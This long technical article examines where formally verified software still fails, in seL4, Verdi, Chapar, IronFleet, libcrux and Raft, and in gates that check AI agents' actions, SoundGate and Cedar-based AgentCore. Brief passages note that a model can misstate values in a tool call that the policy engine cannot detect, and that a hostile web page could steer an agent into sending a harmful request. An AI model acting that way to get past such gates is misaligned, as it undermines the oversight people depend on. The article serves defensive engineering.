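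Khan tried to go further by applying Kani, a tool that translates Rust code into logical formulas and checks all inputs up to a limit, to SoundGate. The attempt failed because the search got stuck in the standard library's collections before it reached the gate's own logic. The algorithm fits in five lines, but it stores its records in general-purpose hash tables, which are much harder to analyze. Khan published the log of the failed attempt and does not claim a refinement proof.

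The different methods found real defects. Random testing of the gate revealed that an agent could resubmit a held action marked as not needing approval. SoundGate released the action but kept the old hold, so a later approval could release it again. TLC then found that a late rejection could mark an already released action as rejected, and Verus flagged the same step. Khan fixed both defects and added tests for them. Another passage of the paper reports that the verification work found two different defects, one in the reuse of keys across runs and one in the deletion of old records, so the full list may be longer.

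The published pseudocode still has the first defect because it never checks whether an identity is already on hold. Code that followed it exactly would release a held action if the agent resubmitted that action without the approval flag. A developer who rebuilt the gate from the paper instead of the code could reintroduce the defect.

### What SoundGate still trusts

SoundGate's trusted computing base includes the Rust compiler and standard library, the lock that makes requests run one at a time, the code that decodes messages, the network software and the operating system. It also includes the cryptographic code that authenticates human decisions and the conformance test.

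Khan argues that most faults in these components would be safe, because a lost or garbled request produces no release. To test this, Khan sent 180,000 malformed inputs to a running server, and none produced a release. Khan acknowledges two exceptions, which are that a fault in the code that writes replies could turn a refusal into a release, and that a faulty collection could give the wrong answer about whether it contains an identity.

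Crashes need separate treatment because a gate that lost its record of releases could repeat them. SoundGate can write each change to a log on disk before it answers. After a crash, it ignores an incomplete last entry, which it had never confirmed, but will not start if it finds damage earlier in the log. Khan supports this design with a proof sketch on paper and restart tests. Another version keeps three copies of the gate's records so that it can continue if one copy fails. Khan tested this version as three processes on a single machine. It uses the same gate code, but Khan did not verify the software that keeps the three copies in agreement.

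### Generating code from the proof

Extraction generates code from the definitions in the proof, so there is no need to compare the verified logic with a separate implementation. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* combines extraction with testing for Mashin, a system that runs AI workflows.

In the paper's Rocq model, a program cannot act directly. It can only issue directives, such as a request to call a language model or contact a website. An interpreter performs four checks before each directive and three recording steps afterwards. If a check fails, the interpreter enters an endless loop and the action never happens. The main theorem is that every program run by this interpreter satisfies a predicate called `gov_safe`, which uses a flag to track whether a check has taken place:

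```
a check happens     -> the flag becomes true, whatever the answer
an action happens   -> permitted only if the flag is true
```

The `gov_safe` predicate is weaker than its name suggests. As defined in the paper, the flag becomes true even if the check fails, and nothing sets it back to false. A program could fail one check, ignore the result, perform any number of actions and still satisfy `gov_safe`. Mashin's interpreter does not behave this way, because it checks every directive and stops at a refusal. But that protection comes from the interpreter's definition and from a separate theorem that a denied directive causes no action. Someone who replaced the interpreter and proved only `gov_safe` for the new one would have a much weaker guarantee.

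To connect the model to the running system, the project has a second specification that is closer to the real software. It covers trust levels, permissions and a tamper-evident record of events. A 148-line reference interpreter expresses this specification in Elixir, the language of the runtime. Random tests checked seven properties with 10,000 inputs each, which gives the total of over 70,000. One property was that the specification and the runtime always allow the same directives. The project also has 36 conformance tests, one for each theorem about the specification.

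The random tests found a bug on the 188th input. The interpreter required a permission for running commands that the runtime did not list under that name, so the runtime refused a command that the specification allowed. The error was on the safe side, but unit tests had missed it because each component worked correctly alone. After the fix, the tests found no disagreements. By the rule of three, 10,000 inputs limit the rate of disagreement for each property to about 3 in 10,000, which is roughly a thousand times weaker than SoundGate's limit. The same warning about the test distribution applies.

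The paper is inconsistent about what these tests compared. Most passages describe them as comparing the reference interpreter with the deployed runtime, but according to the limitations section, they did not cover the runtime directly. The bug supports the first account because it was in the runtime's own list.

The paper also appears to give conflicting accounts of extraction. According to one passage, a decision-making kernel generated by Rocq now runs inside Mashin. According to another, the project did not extract code "to the runtime language". Both could be true, because Rocq generates OCaml code, which the Elixir runtime can call through an interface for external code. The kernel's logic would then come from the proof, but the guarantee would still depend on the translation to OCaml, that interface, the virtual machine and the operating system. Even a correct kernel could allow a request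 it should refuse if the runtime passed it the wrong trust level.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has used generated code on a much larger scale. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* (2025) describes a new version of the engine that decides who may access AWS customers' resources. Engineers wrote and verified it in Dafny and then compiled it to Java. The Java closely follows the Dafny source because it had to be readable enough for other engineers to debug and trust.

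The team had a proof and generated code, but still compared the results with 10¹⁵ samples from production before deployment. *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* reports 34 trillion requests a day for AWS, so this is about a month of traffic. The team needed this comparison because the new engine had to reproduce the behavior customers already relied on, and the proof could not establish that the specification described that behavior. Production samples also largely avoid the problem of an artificial test distribution, at least until customers start using the system differently.

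### Cedar and its two implementations

AWS wrote Cedar's running code separately from its verified model. Cedar is an open-source language for writing policies about who may do what. Each policy either permits or forbids certain requests, and the engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes an executable model in Lean, proofs about that model, and a production engine in Rust. The Lean model has 1,673 lines and is short enough for people to read as a specification. The Rust code has 15,693 lines, because it also includes optimizations, useful error messages and a parser.

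The proofs establish that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy, that the engine denies a request if no policy permits it, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. The hardest proof concerned the validator, which checks policies against a description of the application's data before they are used. This proof guarantees that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided that the requests match the description. Validation matters for safety because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. If a forbid policy refers to a misspelled attribute, the engine may allow a request that it should have blocked.

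While working on the proofs, Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs in the validator. One could make the validator run forever on certain inputs, and random tests had missed this bug because such inputs are extremely rare.

Testing found another 21 bugs. Ten came from comparing the Lean model with the Rust code, and 11 came from checking other properties, such as whether a policy stays the same after being printed and read back. Some of the disagreements came from errors in the Lean model. In one case, it rejected a valid form of internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users.

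The paper also lists nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator had failed to produce. Another three involved malformed policies or data descriptions, which the generator did not systematically create. The last three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the missed bugs was in the Rust version of the `in` operator, which determines, for example, whether a user belongs to a group. This operator is central to authorization, and the team had a verified model of it, but comparing the Rust code with the model still did not reveal the error.

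A large number of tests can therefore be less useful than it seems. The team found that 35.5% of the policy conditions from one of its generators were just "true" or "false", which exercised very little of the engine. A new expression generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered the stronger methods and rejected them. They could have compiled the Lean code to C and deployed the result. The Lean authorizer was faster in testing, taking a median of 6 microseconds per request compared with 10 for the Rust one. But few developers know Lean, it has few libraries, and errors in generated C code are difficult to trace. C also lacks Rust's memory safety, so a bug in the Lean compiler could create a security flaw. Proving the Rust code correct was not practical either, because the available tools could not handle much of the standard library. Khan had a similar problem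 with Kani two years later.

### Cedar as a gate for agents

AWS now uses Cedar to control agents' tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service in March. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools refuses everything by default. For each call that passes through the gateway, the Cedar engine evaluates the customer's policies and allows or denies the call.

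AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy that allows bulk discounts only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the language model cannot change, but the model itself supplies the number of items in its tool call. Cedar can reliably refuse a call that lists 40 items. If the customer ordered 40 and the model writes 60, Cedar cannot detect the error unless the application supplies the real number. The theorems about Cedar cover how it decides on a request, not whether the data in the request is accurate.

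They also do not cover the code that delivers the request to the engine. Engineers use the term "shim layer" for unverified code that connects a verified core to the surrounding system. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a software vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the shim layer of CedarJava, a library that lets Java programs use the Rust engine. In some cases, data could change type on its way from Java to Rust, so that a plain record became an entity, the kind of object that represents a user or a resource. The engine could then evaluate every policy correctly and still reach the wrong decision. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and CedarJava's developers have since fixed it.

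### Why every change reopens the gap

A proof about an abstract model remains valid when developers change the code, but the evidence connecting the model to the code may not. If someone gave SoundGate a way to approve several held actions at once, the 12 million comparisons would provide no evidence about the new feature, because none of them used it.

When the code changes, the work needed to keep it connected to the proof depends on the method. With conformance testing, developers have to add a new feature to the code, the model and the test generator. If they forget the generator, the tests will still pass without trying the feature. Developers have to rerun bounded checks, and a new feature may make the search too large. With extraction, they have to change the proof's source and regenerate the code, because editing the generated code by hand would break its connection to the proof.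 They have to repair a refinement proof before it applies to the new version. This work can be difficult to organize at a company like AWS, where, according to *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, many developers working on the surrounding code are unfamiliar with formal methods.

SoundGate's logic exists in four forms: the TLA+ specification, the Verus model, the executable transcription and the Rust code. The random comparison covers only the last two. If a developer made the same change to both but left the Verus model as it was, the comparison would pass and the proof would still be correct for that model, but it would no longer describe the deployed gate.

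The Cedar team tries to catch such differences early. It tests all supported versions every day, running each set of tests for six hours. It also saves useful inputs with each version and runs them whenever developers change the code. These inputs exposed errors in early versions of new features before the daily tests ran.

Keeping the model separate from the code allows either to be replaced without rewriting the other. Cedar's first model was in Dafny. Cedar's *Port Cedar formalization to Lean* (2023) proposed moving it to Lean, and the team did so without changing the Rust engine.

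Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, gives an idea of what it costs to keep the models current. SymCert is a verified framework for analyzing Cedar policies, for example to find out whether two sets of policies allow the same requests. Three additions to the language required changes to both Cedar's main model and SymCert:

| New feature | Cedar model and proofs | SymCert model and proofs |
|---|---|---|
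| Enumerated entity types | 3 person-days | A few minutes |
| Dates and durations | 26 person-days | 8 person-days |
| Entity tags | 1 person-day | 4 person-days |

Some of the time spent on dates and durations went into resolving ambiguities in the proposed feature, which would also have caused trouble in the Rust code. The figures exclude time spent writing and testing the Rust versions.

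## Where have formally verified systems failed?

The CedarJava flaw was in the shim layer, and the engine behind it worked correctly. Verified agent gates are too new to show whether this is typical, but some verified operating systems, data stores and cryptographic libraries have existed for many years, and people have published the bugs they found in them.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

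Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service can survive a crash. In each case, the developers had proved properties of the server code itself, which Khan did not manage for SoundGate. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

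| System | What it provides | Shim layer | Verification tools | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Servers that agree on the order of requests, using the MultiPaxos protocol | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | The same service, using the Raft protocol | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | A data store in which anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The team read the code, documentation and specifications, guessed what could go wrong and wrote tests to check. They also built a fuzzer, a program that disturbs the network and the file system in ways the operating system permits, such as by reordering packets or interrupting a disk write. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. The developers confirmed every problem the team reported, although they disagreed about whether one was a bug.

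One of the Verdi bugs involved partial reads. Verdi's clients send requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes with no marks between messages, so a read may return only part of a request. Verdi's developers had assumed that each read would return a whole request. When a request arrived in two pieces, the shim layer tried to decode the first piece and the server crashed. The fix is to collect the pieces until the request is complete.

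Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, which can lose, reorder or duplicate packets, and a bug made them apply an update every time it arrived. In a test, client A stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". Client B read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. The server used by client C then received a second copy of A's first update and overwrote "Request" with "NA". Client C could now see the reply but not the request that caused it, which Chapar is supposed to prevent.

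Before applying an update, Chapar's servers checked only that everything it depended on had already arrived. A duplicate of an old update passes this check. The algorithm came from earlier research that assumed a reliable network, where duplicates do not occur. Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network has the properties stated in their formal model. That is correct, but UDP does not have those properties.

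Of the 11 shim-layer bugs, five concerned communication, three concerned disk operations and three concerned resource limits. Nine made servers crash or hang. A more worrying bug, one of the other two, affected how a Verdi server restarted. The server tried to open its last saved snapshot and treated any failure to open the file as proof that no snapshot existed. A brief shortage of memory could therefore make the server start without its old data and answer requests as if that data had never existed.

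Another crash came from code that Coq had generated from a verified definition. A function that searched a list ran out of stack memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function computed the right answer, but the proof did not cover how much memory it needed.

### Errors in specifications and tools

IronFleet's specification did not require that each request take effect only once. The server did remove duplicate requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness left handling duplicates to the application. They later added a comment to the code explaining this. An application developer who expected the usual guarantee could still have charged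 a customer twice.

Chapar's specification error was in an example client for uploading photos. The client was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo. Instead, it rechecked that the post was there, which the program had just confirmed, so the check could never fail.

The tool bugs could have hidden any error. IronFleet's build program checked the verifier's output to see whether a proof had succeeded, but it stopped reading at the summary line, before the message that the prover had crashed. The downloadable package also contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed every time. Together, these two bugs made the build program report every program as correct, including one that asserted "false". The remaining bug made Dafny report success when a user interrupted it. None of these faults was in the part of the verifier that reasons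 about proofs.

### No bugs in the protocols

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and found no errors in how the systems implemented their protocols, despite searching specifically for them. This is impressive because programmers find such protocols very difficult to implement.

For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more features and users. But the proofs cover the protocols, so the difference in protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked.

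The study's explanation is redundancy. If a programmer makes a mistake in verified code, the prover normally rejects it. The mistake can survive only if the specification or the prover also has an error that hides it. Unverified code lacks this second check. The study's results fit this explanation, since IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim-layer bugs.

An earlier study of C compilers, which Fonseca and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern. It uncovered more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, and only 11 of those bugs were in CompCert, which has a correctness proof.

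### Testing what the proofs leave out

The team then built a toolkit called PK that tests only the unverified parts. To test a shim layer, PK connects it to small test programs instead of the verified core and runs them under the fuzzer. One of these programs checks that messages between servers arrive unchanged.

PK tests a specification by disabling random conditions and statements in the code and running the prover again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require whatever the disabled code did. In IronFleet, PK needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement about duplicates, depending on which function it altered. PK tests verification tools more simply, by giving them programs that they should reject.

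PK detected 13 of the 16 bugs, missing the stack overflow, the interrupted verifier and the meaningless check in Chapar's client. This result shows that fairly ordinary tests can find most bugs of these kinds if someone thinks to test the parts around the proof. It doesn't show what share of new bugs PK would catch, because the team designed PK after studying these same bugs.

### What seL4's proofs assume

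seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Its developers completed a proof in 2009 that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. As Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe, they later extended the verification to the compiled machine code, to the enforcement of access rights and to the flow of information between programs. Where the machine-code proof applies, users no longer need to trust the compiler.

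seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on Arm processors are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a valid starting state |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, so they do not affect its behavior |
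| Devices that write directly to memory | They do not overwrite the kernel |
| Leaks through timing | The proof of confidentiality does not cover them |

The list also includes a weaker part of the proof, which concerns virtual memory. The developers proved a set of conditions on how the kernel behaves, but people had to judge whether the set was complete. The developers write on the page that "you have to trust us" on this point.

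The seL4 proofs also cover only some of the combinations of hardware and optional features that the kernel supports. Someone who turns on multicore support, for example, may be running an unverified kernel.

### Defects outside seL4's proofs

Since 2009, testers and users have found no functional correctness defects in seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, according to the project's page about its proofs. The page reports small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including boot code and assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. Both claims come from the project itself, but its release notes describe serious failures in enough detail for others to check where they occurred.

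The release notes for seL4 version 13 list three security fixes in areas without proofs (seL4, 2024). Two of the defects could crash the whole system. Version 14 fixed another critical crash, which had affected virtual machines on Intel processors since version 4 (seL4, 2025).

Version 16 (seL4, 2026) is more relevant because two of its fixes also concern verified configurations. On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program with certain permissions could crash the kernel by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. This defect affected all previous versions. The other defect allowed the contents of one processor register to leak or change when the kernel switched between threads. The proofs assume that cache operations and thread switching work correctly, so they did not catch either defect.

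The critical crash therefore doesn't contradict the claim about verified code. Nobody found an error in a theorem, but a customer using a verified configuration could still have lost the whole system. The problem lay in cache management, which the published list of assumptions does at least name explicitly.

The developers have also extended the proofs to cover more of the kernel. Version 13 added a verified configuration for 64-bit Arm processors. Version 16 came with a functional correctness proof for a RISC-V configuration with a newer scheduler. The developers found a number of the bugs fixed in that release while working on this proof and a similar one for Arm. In 2025, an engineer working on a proof for 64-bit Arm found that the kernel could sometimes undo timer changes made by a virtual machine monitor, the program that manages a virtual machine. Another engineer found the same defect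 independently. Writing a proof therefore helps developers find bugs even before the proof is finished.

### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust, developed by the French company Cryspen. Its makers promoted it as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi, who works at the security company Symbolic Software, began publishing vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, in February 2026.

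*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) counts 13 vulnerabilities. Later versions attribute the libraries it examines to CE Labs. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) describes CE Labs as a new spin-off for cryptographic engineering.

Nine of the vulnerabilities were in unverified code. One was a byte-order error that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could overflow and restart from zero. The library used this counter to give each encrypted message a number that must never repeat, because a repeated number can let an attacker read or forge messages. The library also omitted a required check on public keys, and its code for verifying digital signatures departed from the official standard in two places.

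The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Three of these concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to resist quantum computers. It compresses numbers by rounding them to d bits and later decompresses them. The standard's formula for decompression is

⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

To round a quotient to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor to the dividend, divides, and rounds down. In decompression the divisor is 2^d, so the amount to add is 2^(d−1). libcrux's specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and belongs in the compression formula. With d = 1, it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

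In a post about libcrux's verified code, Symbolic Software describes this error and says the two formulas disagree on every input. This is true for four of the five values of d listed in the post. For d = 11, the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, but the specification is still wrong.

Another error was in the specification of encryption, which left out a step that converts a polynomial from one representation to another before adding it to others. The third was a false lemma, which stated that a function returning 12-bit numbers always returned numbers that fit into one bit. A developer had apparently copied the lemma from a one-bit version.

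In all three cases the Rust code was correct. The specification defined decompression wrongly, and the error survived because the build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. A prover that compared the code with the definition would have reported an error, because the two did not match. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even finished proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

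The false lemma survived for a similar reason. By default, the build system skipped modules that took a long time to verify, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned these checks on. A status document listed the lemma's module as fully verified, although a comment in the module's file marked it "Lax", meaning that the prover had checked it only loosely.

The fourth error, in the specification of a multiplication for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, had a different effect. Proofs about code for certain Intel processors used this specification as an axiom, so they rested on a false statement. Even a prover that works correctly can derive false conclusions from a false axiom.

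Kobeissi sorts these cases into five types of failure at the boundary between proved and trusted code. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives a later total of 16 vulnerabilities in six projects and describes them as unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms.

### Cryspen's reply

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a response on behalf of Cryspen, argues that bugs in verified projects usually appear in the unverified parts. Its example is HACL*, an older verified library used in Firefox and Linux, which has 135,000 lines of generated code and another 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the library's developers twice found errors in the specifications, but more often users found bugs in the unverified part.

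Bhargavan acknowledged two bugs in libcrux, one in a wrapper around HACL* code and one in code that replaced a missing processor instruction, and took responsibility for the second. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) confirms that the replacement code was unverified and could produce wrong keys and invalid signatures on some Arm machines. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors in direct response to that claim.

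| Reported problem | Cryspen's response |
|---|---|
| Wrong results on some Arm machines | Bhargavan conceded the bug, and version 0.0.4 fixed it |
| A duplicated step when generating Ed25519 signing keys | Bhargavan conceded a bug in an unverified wrapper, and Cryspen released a fix |
| A crash caused by a malformed encrypted message | The reply did not mention it, but Cryspen released a fix |
| Repeated message numbers and the missing check on public keys | The reply did not mention them |
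| Errors in the ML-KEM specification and proofs | The reply stated that the verified code had no known bugs |

Cryspen announced the fixes for the signing keys and the crash in an advisory that credits Kobeissi with reporting both. The advisory, recorded in GCVE's *GHSA 435G FCV3 8J26* (2026), rates the severity of the bugs as low. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* rates the same set of bugs as high severity, with a score of 8.7 out of 10. Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of closing its proposed fixes, blocking its account and then merging the same changes four days later.

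The two sides also disagree about how often the proofs run. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen must reverify all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software's account of the skipped modules contradicts this and quotes the build settings that skipped them.

Both sides seem to be partly right. The failures known to have affected users were in unverified code, as Bhargavan's account would predict. Independent tests also support the correctness of libcrux's running ML-KEM code. In *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, bshastry (2026) compared five implementations in about 181 million calls and found no differences, and libcrux produced the same bytes as two of the others in a test of encryption with fixed inputs. But the status document described proofs as complete when the prover had not checked them, so users could not know which parts to test more carefully. That failure is unrelated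 to the limits of formal verification.

### How to disclose a verification claim

Bhargavan agreed that claims about verification need to be precise and announced changes to Cryspen's documentation. On its *libcrux library* web page, Cryspen now describes verification as eliminating certain bugs from "large sections of its codebase". In the library's documentation, Cryspen also warns that libcrux is still a pre-release version and asks people to contact the developers before using it in production.

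Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of AWS's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the gaps, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they described what was verified.

AWS's library uses ML-KEM code from mlkem-native, and its developers publish a document on the scope, assumptions and risks of their proofs and ask readers to report risks it leaves out. According to bshastry, the proofs about the C code cover memory and type safety, while those about the assembly code also cover whether it computes the right result. Code can be memory-safe and type-safe and still compute the wrong key, so a buyer who reads only "formally verified" can't tell whether the result has been proved correct.

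*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) suggests that anyone reviewing a claim of formal verification should ask whether the formal specification is right, whether the properties are the right ones for the code, and what the result assumes. The paper states that its own proofs assume that the Rust compiler works and that callers respect the preconditions. The proofs do not establish that secrets are safe from attackers who measure the processor's behavior.

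The libcrux dispute adds a fourth question, whether the prover checked these proofs for the version that people are running. A full disclosure for an airline's gate might read: "We have proved that version 2.1 never releases a cancellation without an earlier clean check on the same reservation. The proof covers the function that makes the decision, but not the message decoder, recovery after a crash or the accuracy of flight data. Our build fails unless the prover accepts every proof." This is less impressive than "formally verified", but it shows the airline what it still has to test.

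It is also useful to know how much of a verification people have to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's main library at the machine-code level. It reports 6.5 million lines of proof, which a small program checks, and about 26,000 lines of definitions that people have to trust.

### Raft without a proof of the code

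Most developers who start from a formal specification never prove anything about their code. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, is a good test of this approach because it has a formal specification in TLA+, a machine-checked proof and a detailed guide for programmers, and hundreds of groups have implemented it.

Lim, writing in 2026 for the testing company Antithesis, reports bugs in every Raft implementation the company tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In the test, three servers received random commands, and each kept a running hash, a short fingerprint of all the commands it had applied. If two servers had applied the same number of commands but had different hashes, they had violated Raft's main guarantee. Network failures were enough to cause this, without any crashes or disk errors.

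Antithesis sells the tool that ran these tests, and it has published details for only one implementation, HashiCorp Raft, which is part of widely used infrastructure software such as Consul and Vault. Those details do include logs and an explanation of each bug.

The worst bug involves Raft's numbered terms. Each term has at most one leader, which labels every new command with the term's number. Suppose server A is the leader for term 5, but the other servers have already elected B for term 6. A, still acting as leader, receives a command and prepares to record it. Before it does, a routine message from B changes A's term number to 6. A then records its command with the label 6, although it was never the leader for that term. B may record a different command at the same position with the same label. The servers cannot distinguish the two entries, so their data can diverge permanently.

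This is a check-to-use race. It cannot happen in Raft's specification, where a server finishes handling one message before it starts the next. HashiCorp Raft also handles most messages this way, but it processes these routine messages on a separate thread, presumably to avoid unnecessary elections. This optimization broke an assumption the Raft paper never states explicitly.

The other two bugs could leave a server or the whole cluster unable to make progress. One was in a feature for handing leadership to another server, and the other in the code for catching up from a snapshot. The TLA+ specification covers neither feature, so even a perfect translation of it into code would not have prevented these bugs.

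A proof of HashiCorp's code would probably have exposed the race, because it would have had to account for the extra thread. But proofs of multithreaded code are much harder, and Verdi's developers avoided that difficulty by building a simpler program. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in Verdi, but that doesn't show that a proof would have prevented the race, because none of the three systems they studied used several threads at once.

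### What transfers to agent gates

Agent gates also have shim layers, and most of them could have the bugs found in Verdi and Chapar. A crash in a data store interrupts the service, which replication was supposed to prevent. But many of the crashes that Fonseca and colleagues found would be fairly harmless in a gate like SoundGate, because an action doesn't run if the gate doesn't respond.

Duplicates and lost records would be more dangerous. A gate that processed the same approval twice could refund a customer twice. A gate that treated an unreadable record of past actions as empty, as Verdi did with its snapshot, could repeat old actions. SoundGate's log on disk is meant to prevent such repeats.

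PK's methods should also work well for gates. To test the specification of the airline rule, a developer could remove the code that compares reservation numbers and run the prover again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification allows a check on somebody else's trip. Developers can also give the prover a false theorem on every build to confirm that it is running. This takes little effort and could have caught the fault in IronFleet's build program.

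The absence of protocol bugs is encouraging for a gate's decision logic, which is usually much simpler than Raft. But simpler logic may also have fewer bugs for a proof to prevent, and a larger share of the remaining risk would be in the surrounding code.

The comparison is weakest for that surrounding code. All the older systems have narrow interfaces. seL4 accepts a fixed set of system calls, and Chapar's clients can only read and write values. A public standard determines the correct output for ML-KEM, so testers could compare five libraries. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the parts that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, short enough for one person to read carefully.

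An agent with a shell or a web browser has nothing comparable. Its tools include programs that other people wrote and can change at any time, and no standard defines the correct effect of an arbitrary command. Its inputs are also more hostile. Fonseca and colleagues mostly simulated accidents such as lost packets and failed disk writes, whereas an agent may read a web page written to make the agent send the gate a harmful request.

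## Does proving the code itself remove the gap?

Most bugs in the older systems were in unverified code, so an obvious remedy is to verify more of it. This has usually been too expensive; the proof of seL4, for example, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make verification much cheaper. If a language model writes an invalid proof, no harm is done, because the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Kleppmann considered it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker. Costs did fall sharply within a year, but the claim about the checker needs some qualification.

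### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a joint project between Anthropic and Theorem.

The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library. A fuzzer runs such a test on millions of inputs and looks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this for many open-source libraries. Claude's task was to prove that no input could make a test fail.

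EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that, for each of 239 fuzz tests, the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Inputs under that limit can have up to 512 million bits, so there are roughly 2^512,000,000 possible inputs, and a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them.

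The claim holds in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a formal description of Linux. Each program is single-threaded and contains all the library code it needs. The proofs therefore do not cover multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, or faults in real hardware, as the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out.

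The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Most of Claude's proofs only rule out crashes and similar failures, so comparing them directly with seL4's proof of full functional correctness would be misleading. A calendar library that returned the same date for every input could still be proved free of such failures. The proofs also leave out functions that no fuzz test calls. When Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the fixed version, and many users may still have the old one. Still, nobody had to rewrite these libraries in a language designed for verification, which makes the result much more relevant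 to ordinary software.

Two other results from the project concern more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. The team then compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard Python interpreter, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences in the remaining 850 or so programs were all due to known edge cases.

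Proofs about compiled code, such as seL4's machine-code proof, remove the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) makes this argument for x86, a processor family that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more common. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 have a proof that covers a whole Linux process on x86, including the standard C library. But a proof about one binary does not transfer to another. If a company compiled one of the 123 libraries for x86, it would be running different machine code from what Claude verified.

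### Agents that write proofs

Coding agents have also become good at proofs that used to require experts. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Their system, Aria, removed the proof of each lemma from an existing library but kept its statement. The agent had to write a new proof without access to the internet or the project's history. If the prover rejected an attempt, Aria returned the failing step and the remaining goal, and the agent could retry up to 30 times.

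| Library | Subject | Lemmas proved | Proved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, core modules | Reasoning about programs with threads and shared memory | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% |
| RustBelt | Safety of Rust's standard library | 217 of 217 | 73% |
| reglang | Theory of regular languages | 318 of 318 | 75.5% |
| iris-lean | Parts of Iris not yet available in Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% |

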